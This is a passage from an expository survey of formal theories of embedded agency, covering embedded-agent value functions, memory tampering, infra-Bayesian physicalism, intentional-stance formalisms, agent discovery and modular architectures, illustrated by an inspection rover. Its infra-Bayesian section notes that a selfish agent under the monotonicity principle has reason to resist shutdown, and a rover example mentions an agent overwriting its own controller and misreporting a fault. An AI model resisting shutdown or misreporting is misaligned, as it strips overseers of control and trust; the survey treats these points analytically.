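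An agent that can act earlier does much better. It works on the taxi plan for four minutes, and if that does not produce a plan that will arrive in time, it boards the train and plans the rest on the way. The train gets it to the terminal in time with probability 0.8, which raises the overall chance of success to $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.85$. But boarding the train rules out the taxi, so acting early risks invalidating a plan that would have worked. A rover could reduce this risk by first driving down a corridor that all its plans share.

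Elboher and colleagues show that finding the best schedule of planning and acting is intractable in general. The same difficulty arises with metalevel rationality, and the practical answer is a rule that takes little computation and usually works. An earlier rule of this kind favours the plans that would lose most from a delay. Its inventors built it into the planner OPTIC, which achieved state-of-the-art results on problems with important external deadlines. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (2024) belongs to the same line of research. Elboher and colleagues' model assumes a deterministic world, in which only the planning time and the unfinished part of each plan are uncertain, so it does not cover the rover's noisy camera.

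### When the environment produces the next agent

Bounded optimality still keeps the machine outside the environment. The rover's processor may be slow, but nothing in the building can damage it or alter what it stores. Orseau and Ring remove this protection in two steps.

They first move the agent's memory into the environment. Let $\pi_t$ be everything in that memory at step $t$, including the agent's program and its records. The agent proposes new contents, $\pi'_t$, but the environment determines the actual contents, $\pi_{t+1}$. If $h$ is the sequence of contents and proposals before step $t$, the value of the agent is

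$$V(\pi_t, h) = \sum_{\pi'_t} \pi_t(\pi'_t) \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid h\,\pi_t\pi'_t)\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(h\,\pi_t\pi'_t\pi_{t+1}) + V(\pi_{t+1},\, h\,\pi_t\pi'_t)\big] .$$

$\pi_t(\pi'_t)$ is the probability that the agent proposes $\pi'_t$, and $\rho$ gives the probability of each possible response by the environment. The utility function $u$ takes values between 0 and 1, $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$, and the weights sum to 1. The formula has no separate actions or percepts. The rover's motors read commands from its memory and its camera writes readings there, so the commands and readings are both part of the exchange. A voltage spike that changes the controller file is also part of the exchange.

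In this version, an imaginary computer outside the world still runs the agent's program, instantly and without limit. The second step gives that job to the environment. The agent's proposal is now just another physical event, so it no longer needs its own sum:

$$\begin{aligned}
\pi^* &= \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde{l}}} V(\pi_1) , \\
V(\pi_{1:t}) &= \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi_{1:t})\,\big[\gamma_{t+1}\, u(\pi_{1:t+1}) + V(\pi_{1:t+1})\big] .
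\end{aligned}$$

Here $\pi_{1:t}$ is the sequence of contents so far, and $\Pi^{\tilde{l}}$ is the set of possible first agents of at most $\tilde{l}$ bits. Without this limit, the best first agent might be infinitely long, because it would have to be ready for every possible world. Orseau and Ring interpret $\tilde{l}$ as the number of bits that the programmers are willing to write. The limit applies only to the first agent, which can later grow as far as its environment allows. The formula needs no time limit, because $\rho$ already determines how much computation is done.

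The formula maximises only once, over the first agent, and the environment carries out everything after that. Orseau and Ring conclude that only whoever writes the first program makes a real choice, and they add that the programmers are also part of the environment.

Survival then matters without any special rule for it. Suppose only two controllers fit within the limit. One earns a utility of 0.9 per step but runs hot, with a 5% chance before each step of corrupting its own file and earning nothing from then on. The other runs cool, earns 0.6 per step and never fails. Over 20 equally weighted steps, the hot controller's expected utility averages about 0.55 per step and the cool one's 0.60, so the cool one is better. In a model that kept the file outside the building, the heat couldn't corrupt it, and the hot controller would be better.

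In Orseau and Ring's Game of Life example, utility is 1 as long as a pattern in the agent's patch of cells, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a good initial patch must somehow avoid them. The patch need not contain a representation of the utility function, and the heart may drift away from the original cells. As the agent and its surroundings interact, the boundary between them may blur, and $\pi_t$ may become just the part of the world that the utility function scores.

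### Memories that the environment can change

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring study a simpler case, in which the environment can change the agent's record of the past but not its program. A deterministic agent can check the record only by looking for an action that it would not have taken after the recorded observations. If it finds one, the record must be false.

An environment can get past this check by letting the record grow for a while, deleting the latest part, changing the last observation that remains, and then repeating the process. Each recorded action depends only on earlier observations, so it is still what the agent would have done. A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argue that the environment can fool a reward-seeking agent any number of times even with one. Such agents settle into predictable behaviour in some environments,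 so the environment can compute what the agent would have done in a different past and write that past into the agent's memory. An agent that seeks knowledge seems harder to deceive, because no environment can keep predicting its actions. The arguments about both kinds of agent are informal.

They do prove that an alterable memory can make randomness necessary. In their example, the environment resets the agent's memory to the same contents after each of the first two steps. From then on, it gives a reward whenever the agent's action differs from its second action, and otherwise gives nothing and resets the memory again. A deterministic agent always does the same thing with the same memory, so it repeats its second action and earns nothing forever. With two possible actions, an agent that tosses a coin earns a reward on half the steps. (With $n$ actions, the average is $1 - 1/n$. The paper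 gives $1/n$, which is correct only for two.)

The environment is contrived, but a rover could get stuck in a similar way. If it loses its memory and restarts every time it hits a jammed door, it may drive at that door until its battery runs out. A rover that chose at random would eventually try the hatch, and one with a reliable memory could record that the door was jammed.

An agent that knows its memory may be false has to judge which environments would probably have produced what it now remembers. It does not know what it did before, or even how many steps have passed. Orseau and Ring propose averaging over every sequence of actions it could have taken, but they suspect there may be no uniquely correct way to assign these probabilities.

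### Does space-time embedding assume too little?

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the full equation is a useful theory of intelligence, though they grant that it seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness. One reason is that almost any program is optimal for some choice of $\rho$. For example, if the environment deletes every controller except one that spins the rover in circles, spinning in circles is the best policy. Orseau and Ring mention a related result for environments that contain the agent's code. For every reward-seeking agent, there is such an environment that never rewards it and always rewards every other agent. So no agent can do as well as all the others in every environment, even in the long run.

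One reply is that the equation defines a problem, and the assumptions belong in $\rho$. Orseau and Ring suggest a universal prior adjusted by everything people know about the real world, but they admit that people know far too little about $\rho$. Russell and Subramanian's definition is nearly as general, but it led to theorems once they specified simple machines and deadlines. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) also adopts the framework, as a more realistic alternative to AIXI, which has a perfect memory.

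This defends the equation as a definition of success, but Wyeth and Hutter asked for a theory of intelligence. The equation doesn't represent learning, prediction or perception separately, and nobody has used it to show what a good first agent would look like. Orseau and Ring concede that for narrow AI it might be a step backward from bounded optimality, because it hides the loop of perceiving and acting.

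### A finite agent in a larger world

Lewandowski and colleagues add some of the missing structure. They start from the "big world hypothesis" that the world is so much larger than any agent that an agent should keep adapting instead of converging on a fixed solution. Researchers usually test this idea by imposing a limit on the agent, such as a small memory. Lewandowski and colleagues instead derive the limit from the fact that the agent is inside the world.

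A "universal-local" environment can simulate any algorithm, and every small part of it changes according to the same rule, which depends only on nearby parts. The Game of Life is one such environment, in which each cell's next state depends only on its present state and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is an automaton inside this environment, with some cells for input, some for output and a finite set for its internal state. Because it has only finitely many internal states, there are patterns of behaviour that it cannot produce, however large it is.

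Lewandowski and colleagues then propose a goal that rewards continual adaptation. Let $b$ be the record of the agent's inputs and outputs, and let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $x$. The agent's interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

$$I_T = K(b_{t:t+T-1}) - K(b_{t:t+T-1} \mid b_{0:t-1}) ,$$

where the second term is the length of the shortest program that prints the future record when given the past one. A rover that only ever looks at the same blank wall has almost no interactivity, because a short program can print its future without any help from the past. One that moves at random also has almost none, because its past does not help to predict its future. Interactivity is high when behaviour is complex but the past makes it predictable.

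They argue that an agent's maximum interactivity rises with its capacity and cannot exceed that capacity by more than a constant. The proof of the upper limit assumes that the agent generates its whole record, but the record includes outside inputs. If the rover's camera faced a screen that showed a long, patternless film twice, the rover's interactivity would be high during the second showing even if it had hardly any memory. The limit is more secure when the agent observes only its own actions.

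The experiments use that setting, but no program can compute $K$ in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues substitute prediction errors. They compare a predictor that keeps learning with a frozen copy of it, and train a policy to produce actions that the learning predictor can predict but the frozen one cannot. Deep linear networks kept producing such actions, in a slowly changing wave. Adding layers helped a lot, and widening them helped a little. Standard nonlinear networks collapsed into actions with no predictable structure. The predictor was linear in both cases, which may have favoured the linear policies.

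Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning. Part of this follows directly from the measure, since a predictor that stops learning makes the same errors as its frozen copy, so the difference between their errors is zero. It is unclear why a rover should seek interactivity. A rover that has found the fault, sent its report and parked has done its job, although its interactivity is close to zero. Lewandowski and colleagues call the link between interactivity and adaptability a speculative thesis. They suggest that an agent able to sustain high interactivity would also be able to learn other goals.

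### Which computations is the universe running?

Lewandowski and colleagues stipulate which cells make up the agent, whereas infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, lets an agent infer where its own computation is taking place. In AXRP's podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains that infra-Bayesianism is for cases where one cannot assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. An agent smaller than its world is always in this situation.

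An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the best expected result in the worst case. For example, a rover might assume only that its camera is right between 60% and 80% of the time. If it looks once and reports what it saw, its report will be right 60% of the time in the worst case.

In the physicalist version, each hypothesis combines beliefs about the physical world with beliefs about what programs output, including the agent's own program. An operation called the bridge transform determines which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe is running a program if the physical facts depend on its output. Suppose a program outputs either "cross" or "stay". There will be wheel tracks in the doorway with probability 0.9 if the output is "cross", and with probability 0.2 if it is "stay", because other machines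 use the door. The difference between these probabilities, 0.7, is the lowest probability the agent can give to the program's running.

The agent's goals are also about computations, specifically which programs run and what they output, so they need not change when the agent adopts a new theory of physics. A goal of making diamonds, for instance, is about computations that simulate the physics of diamonds. A "selfish" agent cares about the experiences of its own program. A selfish rover would count the replacement of its controller file as death, because its old program would stop running.

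The most disputed part of the theory is the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never make the universe worse, for given outputs. This makes the destruction of everything the worst possible outcome. It also means that extra copies of a selfish agent can never harm it, and that such an agent has a strong reason to resist being shut down. The principle arises because the bridge transform can show that a program is running but never that it isn't, since a closer look at the world might always reveal more computations. Suppose an agent wants to prevent a computation that amounts to suffering. In the worst case, the universe is already running that computation somewhere too small to see, so the agent gains nothing by preventing it elsewhere.

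Many people think some lives are worse than no life at all, but an agent that obeys the monotonicity principle cannot share this preference. Kosoy and Appel found this result odd and considered several explanations, including that humans are not perfect physicalists and that something is wrong with the formalism. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that the problem is not limited to physicalism, because the principle also follows from infra-Bayesianism with some reasonable extra assumptions, and describes this as a significant flaw.

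In 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presented new definitions that remove the requirement. Kosoy had outlined one way to do this, in which a hypothesis can directly specify which computations are running, subject to consistency rules. For example, if the output of one program determines whether another runs, the first must be running too. An agent can then believe that a harmful computation is not running and have a reason to prevent it from running. The drawback is that the agent's beliefs about what is running no longer have to come from its beliefs about physics and program outputs alone.

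## Agency as an interpretation of a physical system

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the physical facts help determine which programs the universe is running, but they might not settle whether the program that moves a rover's wheels believes or wants anything. On one view, an observer ascribes beliefs and goals to a physical system to describe it, and the description is acceptable if the system meets certain conditions. Researchers have defined several of these conditions precisely.

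### Information in a circuit that stores no sentences

In the 1980s, AI researchers usually held that a machine knows a fact if its memory contains a sentence stating the fact or sentences that imply it. Rosenschein's *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (1985) contrasted this view with the situated-automata approach, which defines knowledge by how the machine's states correspond to the states of its environment. Kaelbling and Rosenschein's strict definition follows this approach: a variable carries the information that $p$ only if its present value guarantees $p$.

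Suppose the doorway between the rover's two rooms has a magnet in the floor, and a switch under the rover closes whenever the rover crosses the magnet. A circuit holds one bit, which starts at 0 and flips each time the switch closes. If the rover starts in room 1 and the doorway is the only way between the rooms, the bit is 1 exactly when the rover is in room 2. A value of 1 therefore carries the information that the rover is in room 2, although the circuit contains no sentence to that effect. If the fuse box is in room 2, the same value also carries the information that the rover is in the same room as the fuse box, with no extra storage or computation.

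Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, show how to derive such a circuit from a description of the world. Let $M(v)$ be the condition that the bit's value $v$ stands for, and $M_{in}(u)$ the condition that the input $u$ stands for. Let $S$ turn a condition that holds now into the strongest condition that must hold one step later, and let $R$ choose a value of the bit to represent a condition. The bit's next value is then

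$$f(u,v) = R\big(S(M_{in}(u) \cap M(v))\big) .$$

If the bit is 0 when the switch closes, the rover is crossing from room 1 to room 2, so the bit becomes 1. A compiler called Ruler does this reasoning before the rover starts work. The rover runs only the finished circuit, which takes the same short time at every step.

The information the bit carries depends on which situations the designer counts as possible. If the designer allows that a technician might lift the rover through the service hatch, the bit no longer guarantees anything about the rover's location, even if no technician ever does so. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi found in *What Can Machines Know?* (1986) that the logical properties of this kind of knowledge also depend, sometimes subtly, on assumptions about the system.

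The camera is never certain, so the strict definition cannot help locate the fault. Rosenschein and a visiting student, Michal Irani, developed a probabilistic version. Under the strict definition, if one part of a circuit carries the information that $p$ and another carries the information that $q$, the two together carry both, but probabilities do not combine this simply. For example, a register that stores only the latest reading might give room 1 a probability of 0.8, while a counter beside it shows that room 2 is still one reading ahead, which makes the probability of room 1 0.2. Rosenschein and Irani therefore had the designer state bounds on what each part of the machine's state implies.

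Rosenschein and Kaelbling define goals in the same terms. A state has $p$ as a goal if it carries the information that $p$ implies a fixed top-level goal, which they call "Nirvana". So if the rover has $q$ as a goal and its state carries the information that $p$ implies $q$, it also has $p$ as a goal. They acknowledge the odd result that a contradiction is always a goal, since it implies everything. The designer has to supply Nirvana, so the definition explains how one goal leads to another but not why the rover has any goals.

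### Reading a counter as a belief

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an informal account of how an observer can ascribe goals as well as beliefs to a system, which he called the intentional stance. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, formalise what it means to interpret a machine as having beliefs. An observer chooses an interpretation map, which assigns each of the machine's internal states a probability distribution over hidden facts. The observer also chooses a model of how those facts produce the machine's inputs. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the new state's distribution is the one Bayes' rule gives.

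One of their examples is a machine that stores only the difference between the numbers of two kinds of observation, just like the rover program that stores only $d$. If the observer's model says that the camera is right with probability $a$, the map is

$$P(\text{fault in room 1}) = \frac{r^d}{1+r^d}, \qquad r = \frac{a}{1-a} .$$

With $a = 0.8$, this is the formula from the original rover example. But $a = 0.6$ is just as consistent, because each reading again multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. When $d$ is 2, the first map gives the rover a belief of 0.94 in room 1 and the second gives it 0.69. A map that added 0.1 to the probability for each reading would fail, because Bayes' rule doesn't produce constant increments in probability for any fixed accuracy.

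Virgo and colleagues conclude that an interpretation of a machine is either consistent or not, but that the machine's dynamics alone cannot determine which consistent interpretation is correct. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) also leaves the choice of map to the observer.

Unlike information in the situated-automata sense, these beliefs can be false, because the map depends only on how the machine's own states change. If someone unplugged the camera and fed the results of coin tosses to the counter, the counter would still have a consistent interpretation as a belief about the fault.

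The condition is also very strict about errors inside the machine. Virgo and colleagues show that a machine with finitely many states has a non-trivial interpretation only if some changes of state are impossible. If a voltage spike could turn any contents of the rover's memory into any other, however rarely, we could not interpret the rover as having non-trivial beliefs. They expect similar conditions to exist for approximate inference, which would suit real hardware better.

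Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals. A system counts as solving a POMDP if its states have a consistent interpretation as beliefs about the hidden state and its actions are optimal given those beliefs. Suppose the rover reports as soon as one room is two readings ahead. Several combinations of belief and goal fit this behaviour:

| Attributed camera accuracy | Attributed goal | Cost per look that makes the behaviour optimal |
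|---|---|---|
| 80% | Name the faulty room | About 0.023 to 0.073 |
| 60% | Name the faulty room | About 0.018 to 0.032 |
| 20% | Name the wrong room | About 0.023 to 0.073 |

In the last row, the rover believes its camera is usually wrong, so it concludes that the fault is in the other room and deliberately misreports the location. Observers could agree on everything the rover does and every circuit inside it and still disagree about which row is right.

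### A thermostat as an as-if agent

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider only a system's outward behaviour, not its internal states. They represent an attribution of beliefs and goals to the system by a single object, a "teleo-environment". This imagined environment receives the system's actions and returns percepts, along with a signal of success or failure that the system never sees. The attribution is permissible if the system's policy maximises the probability of at least one success. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) gives the full mathematics.

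For example, a thermostat switches a heater on at 19 degrees or below and off at 20 or above. An observer might attribute to it the belief that the room warms by a degree a minute with the heater on and cools by a degree a minute with it off. The observer might also attribute to it the belief that an inspector will visit once, at an unpredictable time, and the goal that the inspector find the room at 19 or 20 degrees. Given these beliefs and this goal, the thermostat's behaviour is optimal, because it would bring the room to that range as quickly as possible and keep it there. The real room may behave differently, and there may be no inspector.

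Researchers have long disagreed about whether thermostats are agents. McGregor and colleagues argue that a theory should explain in what sense a thermostat behaves as if it were an agent, but they take no position on what a "true" agent needs.

They also prove that an attribution can persist over time. If a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after any exchange of actions and percepts, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated teleo-environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that it also assumes the system has not yet succeeded, whether or not that is true. Suppose the rover has sent its report over a radio link that works 90% of the time. The office listens on channel 1 until a report arrives and then switches to channel 2. If the rover can send once more, it should use channel 1, even though the office has probably switched, because the second message matters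 only if the first one failed. An observer can avoid the extra assumption by choosing a slightly different teleo-environment, in which success can happen only once.

### Every deterministic policy is optimal for something

The difficulty is that this kind of attribution is too easy. For any deterministic policy $\pi$, consider the utility function

$$u_\pi(h_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi \text{ prescribes every action in } h_t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

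Following $\pi$ is optimal, and any departure from it scores 0 from then on. McGregor and colleagues prove the corresponding result for teleo-environments. The observer can interpret the system as believing that its first departure from $\pi$ will make success impossible, which is similar to the belief encoded in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. Policies that involve chance are never uniquely optimal, but they are trivially optimal in an environment where actions make no difference.

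Showing that a system is optimal for some goal does not distinguish agents from anything else, because any behavior is optimal for some goal. By this standard, a rover that drives in circles until its battery is flat is a perfect agent with the goal of driving in circles.

Self-modification raises the same problem. Suppose a rover looks for faults for a week, then overwrites its controller file and drives in circles. An outside observer can describe all of this behavior as one policy, and if that policy is deterministic, some goal makes it optimal throughout. Observers can therefore disagree about whether the rover changed its goal.

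One remedy is to restrict the goals and beliefs an observer may attribute to a system. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour, usually assumes the environment is known. This rules out imaginary inspectors, but many reward functions usually still fit the behaviour. Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018 to attribute a goal only if it gives a shorter description of the system's behaviour. The function $u_\pi$ would fail this test because it contains a complete copy of the policy.

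McGregor and colleagues suspect that the answer is bounded rationality, where a policy need only be the best that a limited system can manage. This seems promising because a goal that accounts for a machine's mistakes as well as its successes is more informative than one tailored to each action. But a system's limits can also undermine the attribution of beliefs to it. Suppose a rover with no memory reaches two identical doors in turn and must enter the second. Any fixed rule fails because it treats both doors the same way, so the rover's best policy is to enter each door it reaches with probability 1/2, which succeeds a quarter of the time. McGregor and colleagues show that in a problem of this kind, no attributed beliefs update in the way described above.

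Dennett held that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others, and McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet capture this difference. Virgo and colleagues suggest that an observer could also use evidence from outside the system, such as which interpretation a machine's designer intended or evolution favoured.

### Looking for agents in the dynamics

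Another approach begins with the laws of a small universe and looks for agents inside it. In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, Biehl and Polani (2017) use a multivariate Markov chain, a grid of variables whose present values determine their next values or the probabilities of those values. The Game of Life is a special case. An entity is a pattern that specifies the values of some of these variables over a period of time and meets a separate criterion. One such criterion requires every part of the pattern to make every other part more probable.

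The laws of the chain already determine what happens, or its probability, so an entity cannot make anything else happen. Biehl and Polani therefore say that an entity acts at time $t$ if another possible entity could occupy the same variables at $t$, in the same surroundings, and differ from it at $t+1$. For example, two possible rovers might stand in the same spot with different values of $d$, so that one looks again and the other reports. If nothing else in the building records the difference in $d$, both are acting, because no one could predict from the surroundings alone whether the rover would look again or report.

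If the thermostat's next state depends only on the present temperature of the room, it never acts in this sense, because identical surroundings always lead to the same next state. McGregor and colleagues could still count it as an as-if agent.

Perception covers every effect of the surroundings on the entity's future, so a voltage spike that alters the rover's controller file counts as a percept. Purely random events count as actions. Biehl and Polani want to exclude these by how they choose entities or by requiring agents to pursue goals, but they have no formal definition of goal-directedness.

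### Would the system act differently?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) test for goals by defining an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the flow, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

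Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$, and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, and the mouse can learn this, it should switch to going left. It should also switch if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

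A further intervention distinguishes ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to reach the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm that labels each variable as a decision, a goal or neither. They prove that the labels are correct under several assumptions, including that agents choose optimally after every intervention.

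The test also helps show whether the rover that drives in circles is trying to do so. An experimenter could swap its motor wires so that its usual commands drive it straight. A rover that was trying to go in circles would change its commands once it learned about the swap, while one stuck in a loop would not. Similar experiments can also reveal beliefs. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) shows that an agent's policy under interventions is enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of its world.

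A finished thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues usually count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent but not the trained policy, which no longer changes.

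Whether a system adapts depends on where the experimenter draws the line between a policy and a change of policy. For example, a rover might run one fixed program that works out which wire drives which motor at the start of each job. The rover counts as adapting if the experimenter compares its behaviour across jobs, even though the program never changes.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on which variables the model includes. If the model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the algorithm labels the mouse's position as its goal. In another of their examples, a learning system has a "critic" that predicts rewards and an "actor" that follows the critic's advice. A detailed model of this system contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model contains one. The algorithm can also merge a human and a robot into a single agent if they share the same goal.

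### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Among other measures, they criticise one by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, which scores a system by how well its behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it optimises a given utility function. They give the example of a mouse whose choices cannot affect the outcome, so that random and optimal behaviour look the same. They regard such cases as fixable, and the original measure already gives a score of zero to a system that cannot affect its supposed goal.

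Their more serious objection is about how specifically to define a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, a rover that tags a leaking pipe might have the goal of tagging that pipe, tagging any leaking pipe, or using up its tags. Other agents add a further problem, because the best action for one mouse may depend on what a second mouse expects it to do, and the calculations quickly become intractable.

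Rajcic and Søgaard argue that different internal states can implement the same goal, so looking inside a system may not reveal its goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against looking inside systems in general, because the classifiers saw only raw weights, whereas other researchers have looked for goal-directedness in a network's activity while it runs.

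They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well the observer's model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. One reply, which they largely accept, is that such measures can still be useful. A better reply is that the result is no longer a matter of opinion once the observer has specified the variables and the candidate goals. Whether the mouse changes direction when the cheese moves is a fact about the mouse, just as a car has a definite speed relative to the road. Experiments can also settle many questions about how finely to specify a goal. For example, if the rover goes on to tag a second leaking pipe, its goal was not just to tag the first.

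This reply rules out a great many attributions, which is enough for most practical purposes. It does not restore a single correct answer, because observers can still choose different variables, and some attributions imply the same results in every experiment that anyone can carry out.

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, object to the whole approach, arguing that predicting behaviour is different from explaining what causes it. They propose that beliefs and desires follow their own laws at a higher level of description and affect the physical level through feedback. The objection is fair against theories based only on outward behaviour. It applies less to interpretation maps, which refer to internal states, or to Kenton and colleagues' test, which involves intervening on causes. Knowing the mechanism would also not always determine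 which interpretation is right, since the rover's counter is completely understood and still has several consistent interpretations.

### A model without internal representation

Enactivists in cognitive science hold that a mind consists in an organism's active engagement with its surroundings. The most radical of them deny that basic minds contain representations. *An enactivist-inspired mathematical model of cognition*, from the University of Oulu, develops a mathematical theory from this premise. It models the agent and its environment as transition systems, which are sets of states with labelled moves between them, and joins the two into one larger system in which no state of the agent stands for anything outside it.

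The central notion is sufficiency. A way of sorting the states of the joint system into classes is sufficient if the present class and the next move always determine the next class. Suppose the rover travels clockwise round a circular corridor with six stops, and two opposite stops have doors. Sorting the stops by what the camera shows, "door" or "no door", is not sufficient, because a stop without a door may be followed by either kind. Splitting the stops without doors into those just after a door and those just before one makes the sorting sufficient, with three classes of two opposite stops each.

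The model's main theorem is that the original classes always have exactly one coarsest sufficient refinement. In the corridor, the refined classes never distinguish one door from the other, because the rover's movements and camera readings provide no way to tell them apart. If the doors had different colours that the camera could detect, there would be six classes. The classes therefore depend on how the rover and the corridor interact, not on the corridor alone.

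A related notion, strategic sufficiency, introduces goals. A sensor is strategically sufficient for a set of states if the agent could, in principle, use it to reach them. There can be several minimal ways to improve a sensor until it meets this condition, and in the model these represent different adaptations to the same demands.

The model shows that a theory can describe skilled behaviour without attributing content to the agent's states, but it doesn't settle whether such attributions are correct. An observer could still apply Rosenschein and Kaelbling's definition to a rover that kept track of these classes, and say that the rover's state carries the information that the next stop has a door.

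## Agency as the joint work of modules

An engineer can build the rover without deciding whether it really has beliefs, but she needs to know what jobs it must do, which component does each job, and what the components send one another. On the engineering view, these facts also explain what makes the rover an agent. Its modules work together to keep it perceiving, choosing and acting in pursuit of its goals.

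An agent's modules must work together. If the rover's camera detects smoke but nothing passes this on to the planner, the rover will carry on with its inspection. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, therefore argues that agency is a property of how a system is organised. His example is a personal assistant that picks up a critical warning from work, a burst of messages about a school event, and an alert that its user has not moved for hours. It could notice and understand all three and still fail by interrupting the user three times or starting with the wrong one.

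### Layered robots and self-managing computers

Early robots such as Shakey planned before they acted. In 1986, Brooks proposed the subsumption architecture, a stack of simple controllers that each connect sensors to motors without a detailed model of the world. On a rover, the lowest layer might steer away from obstacles, the next might wander, and a third might head for unexplored rooms. A higher layer can override a lower one, but the lower one keeps running, so the rover still avoids obstacles if the top layer fails.

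Three-layer designs of the 1990s combined fast reactions with planning. A slow top layer decided what to do, a middle layer put the steps in order, and a fast bottom layer controlled the motors. In *AEROS*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) credit this division with influencing decades of robot design.

IBM's autonomic computing initiative, which began in 2001, applied a loop of this kind to computer systems too complex for people to run by hand. A manager program monitors the system, analyses the data for problems, plans a change and executes it, and all four stages draw on a shared store of knowledge. If a website slows down, the manager might find that one server is handling too many visitors, plan to add a second, and start it. The system perceives and acts on itself, whereas Brooks's layers respond mainly to the robot's surroundings.

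### LeCun's six modules

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, set out a design for machines that learn how the world works and plan with what they have learned. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, calls it a position paper and says that almost all of its ideas have appeared elsewhere. The design has six modules:

- The configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand by adjusting their parameters and directing their attention.
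- Perception estimates the current state of the world from the sensors and extracts what matters for the task.
- The world model fills in what perception missed and predicts future states, including those that would follow from a proposed series of actions. It has to represent several plausible futures, because the world is not fully predictable.
- The cost module outputs a single number, which is higher the worse the agent's situation. One part of it, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and measures immediate trouble such as overheating or low charge. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost.
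- The actor proposes sequences of actions, searches for better ones, and sends commands to the motors.
- Short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states together with their intrinsic costs.

The cost of a state $s$ is a weighted sum,

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s) ,$$

where the $IC_i$ are the hard-wired terms and the $TC_j$ are the critic's learned ones. To train the critic, the system retrieves an old state from memory along with the intrinsic cost some time later, and adjusts the critic to predict that cost from that state. If the rover has often run flat after entering a long corridor on low charge, the critic learns to give entering it a high cost.

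All the modules are differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change to any planned action would change the predicted cost. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, identify this as a difference from reinforcement learning, since the agent can work out the cost of an action without trying it. The planning method, model-predictive control, is an old one from engineering, but here the agent learns the world model.

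### One planning cycle

Suppose the rover is heading for the leaking pipe and a puddle lies in its way. One cycle of planning has seven steps:

1. Perception turns the camera image into an estimated state $s[0]$, and the cost module computes its cost.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, such as driving straight through the puddle.
3. The world model predicts each state from the one before, $s[t+1] = \text{Pred}(s[t], a[t])$.
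4. The cost module adds up the costs of the predicted states.
5. The actor looks for a cheaper sequence, repeating the previous three steps if necessary, and finds a route round the puddle.
6. The actor sends the first action, or the first few, to the wheels.
7. Memory stores the states and their costs, and the cycle starts again with a new image.

The table gives made-up costs for three steps of each route. Water raises the intrinsic cost. The configurator has directed the critic towards reaching the pipe, so the critic gives a higher cost to states further from the pipe.

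| Route | Intrinsic cost | Critic's cost | Total | Total if the critic counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the puddle | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Round the puddle | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

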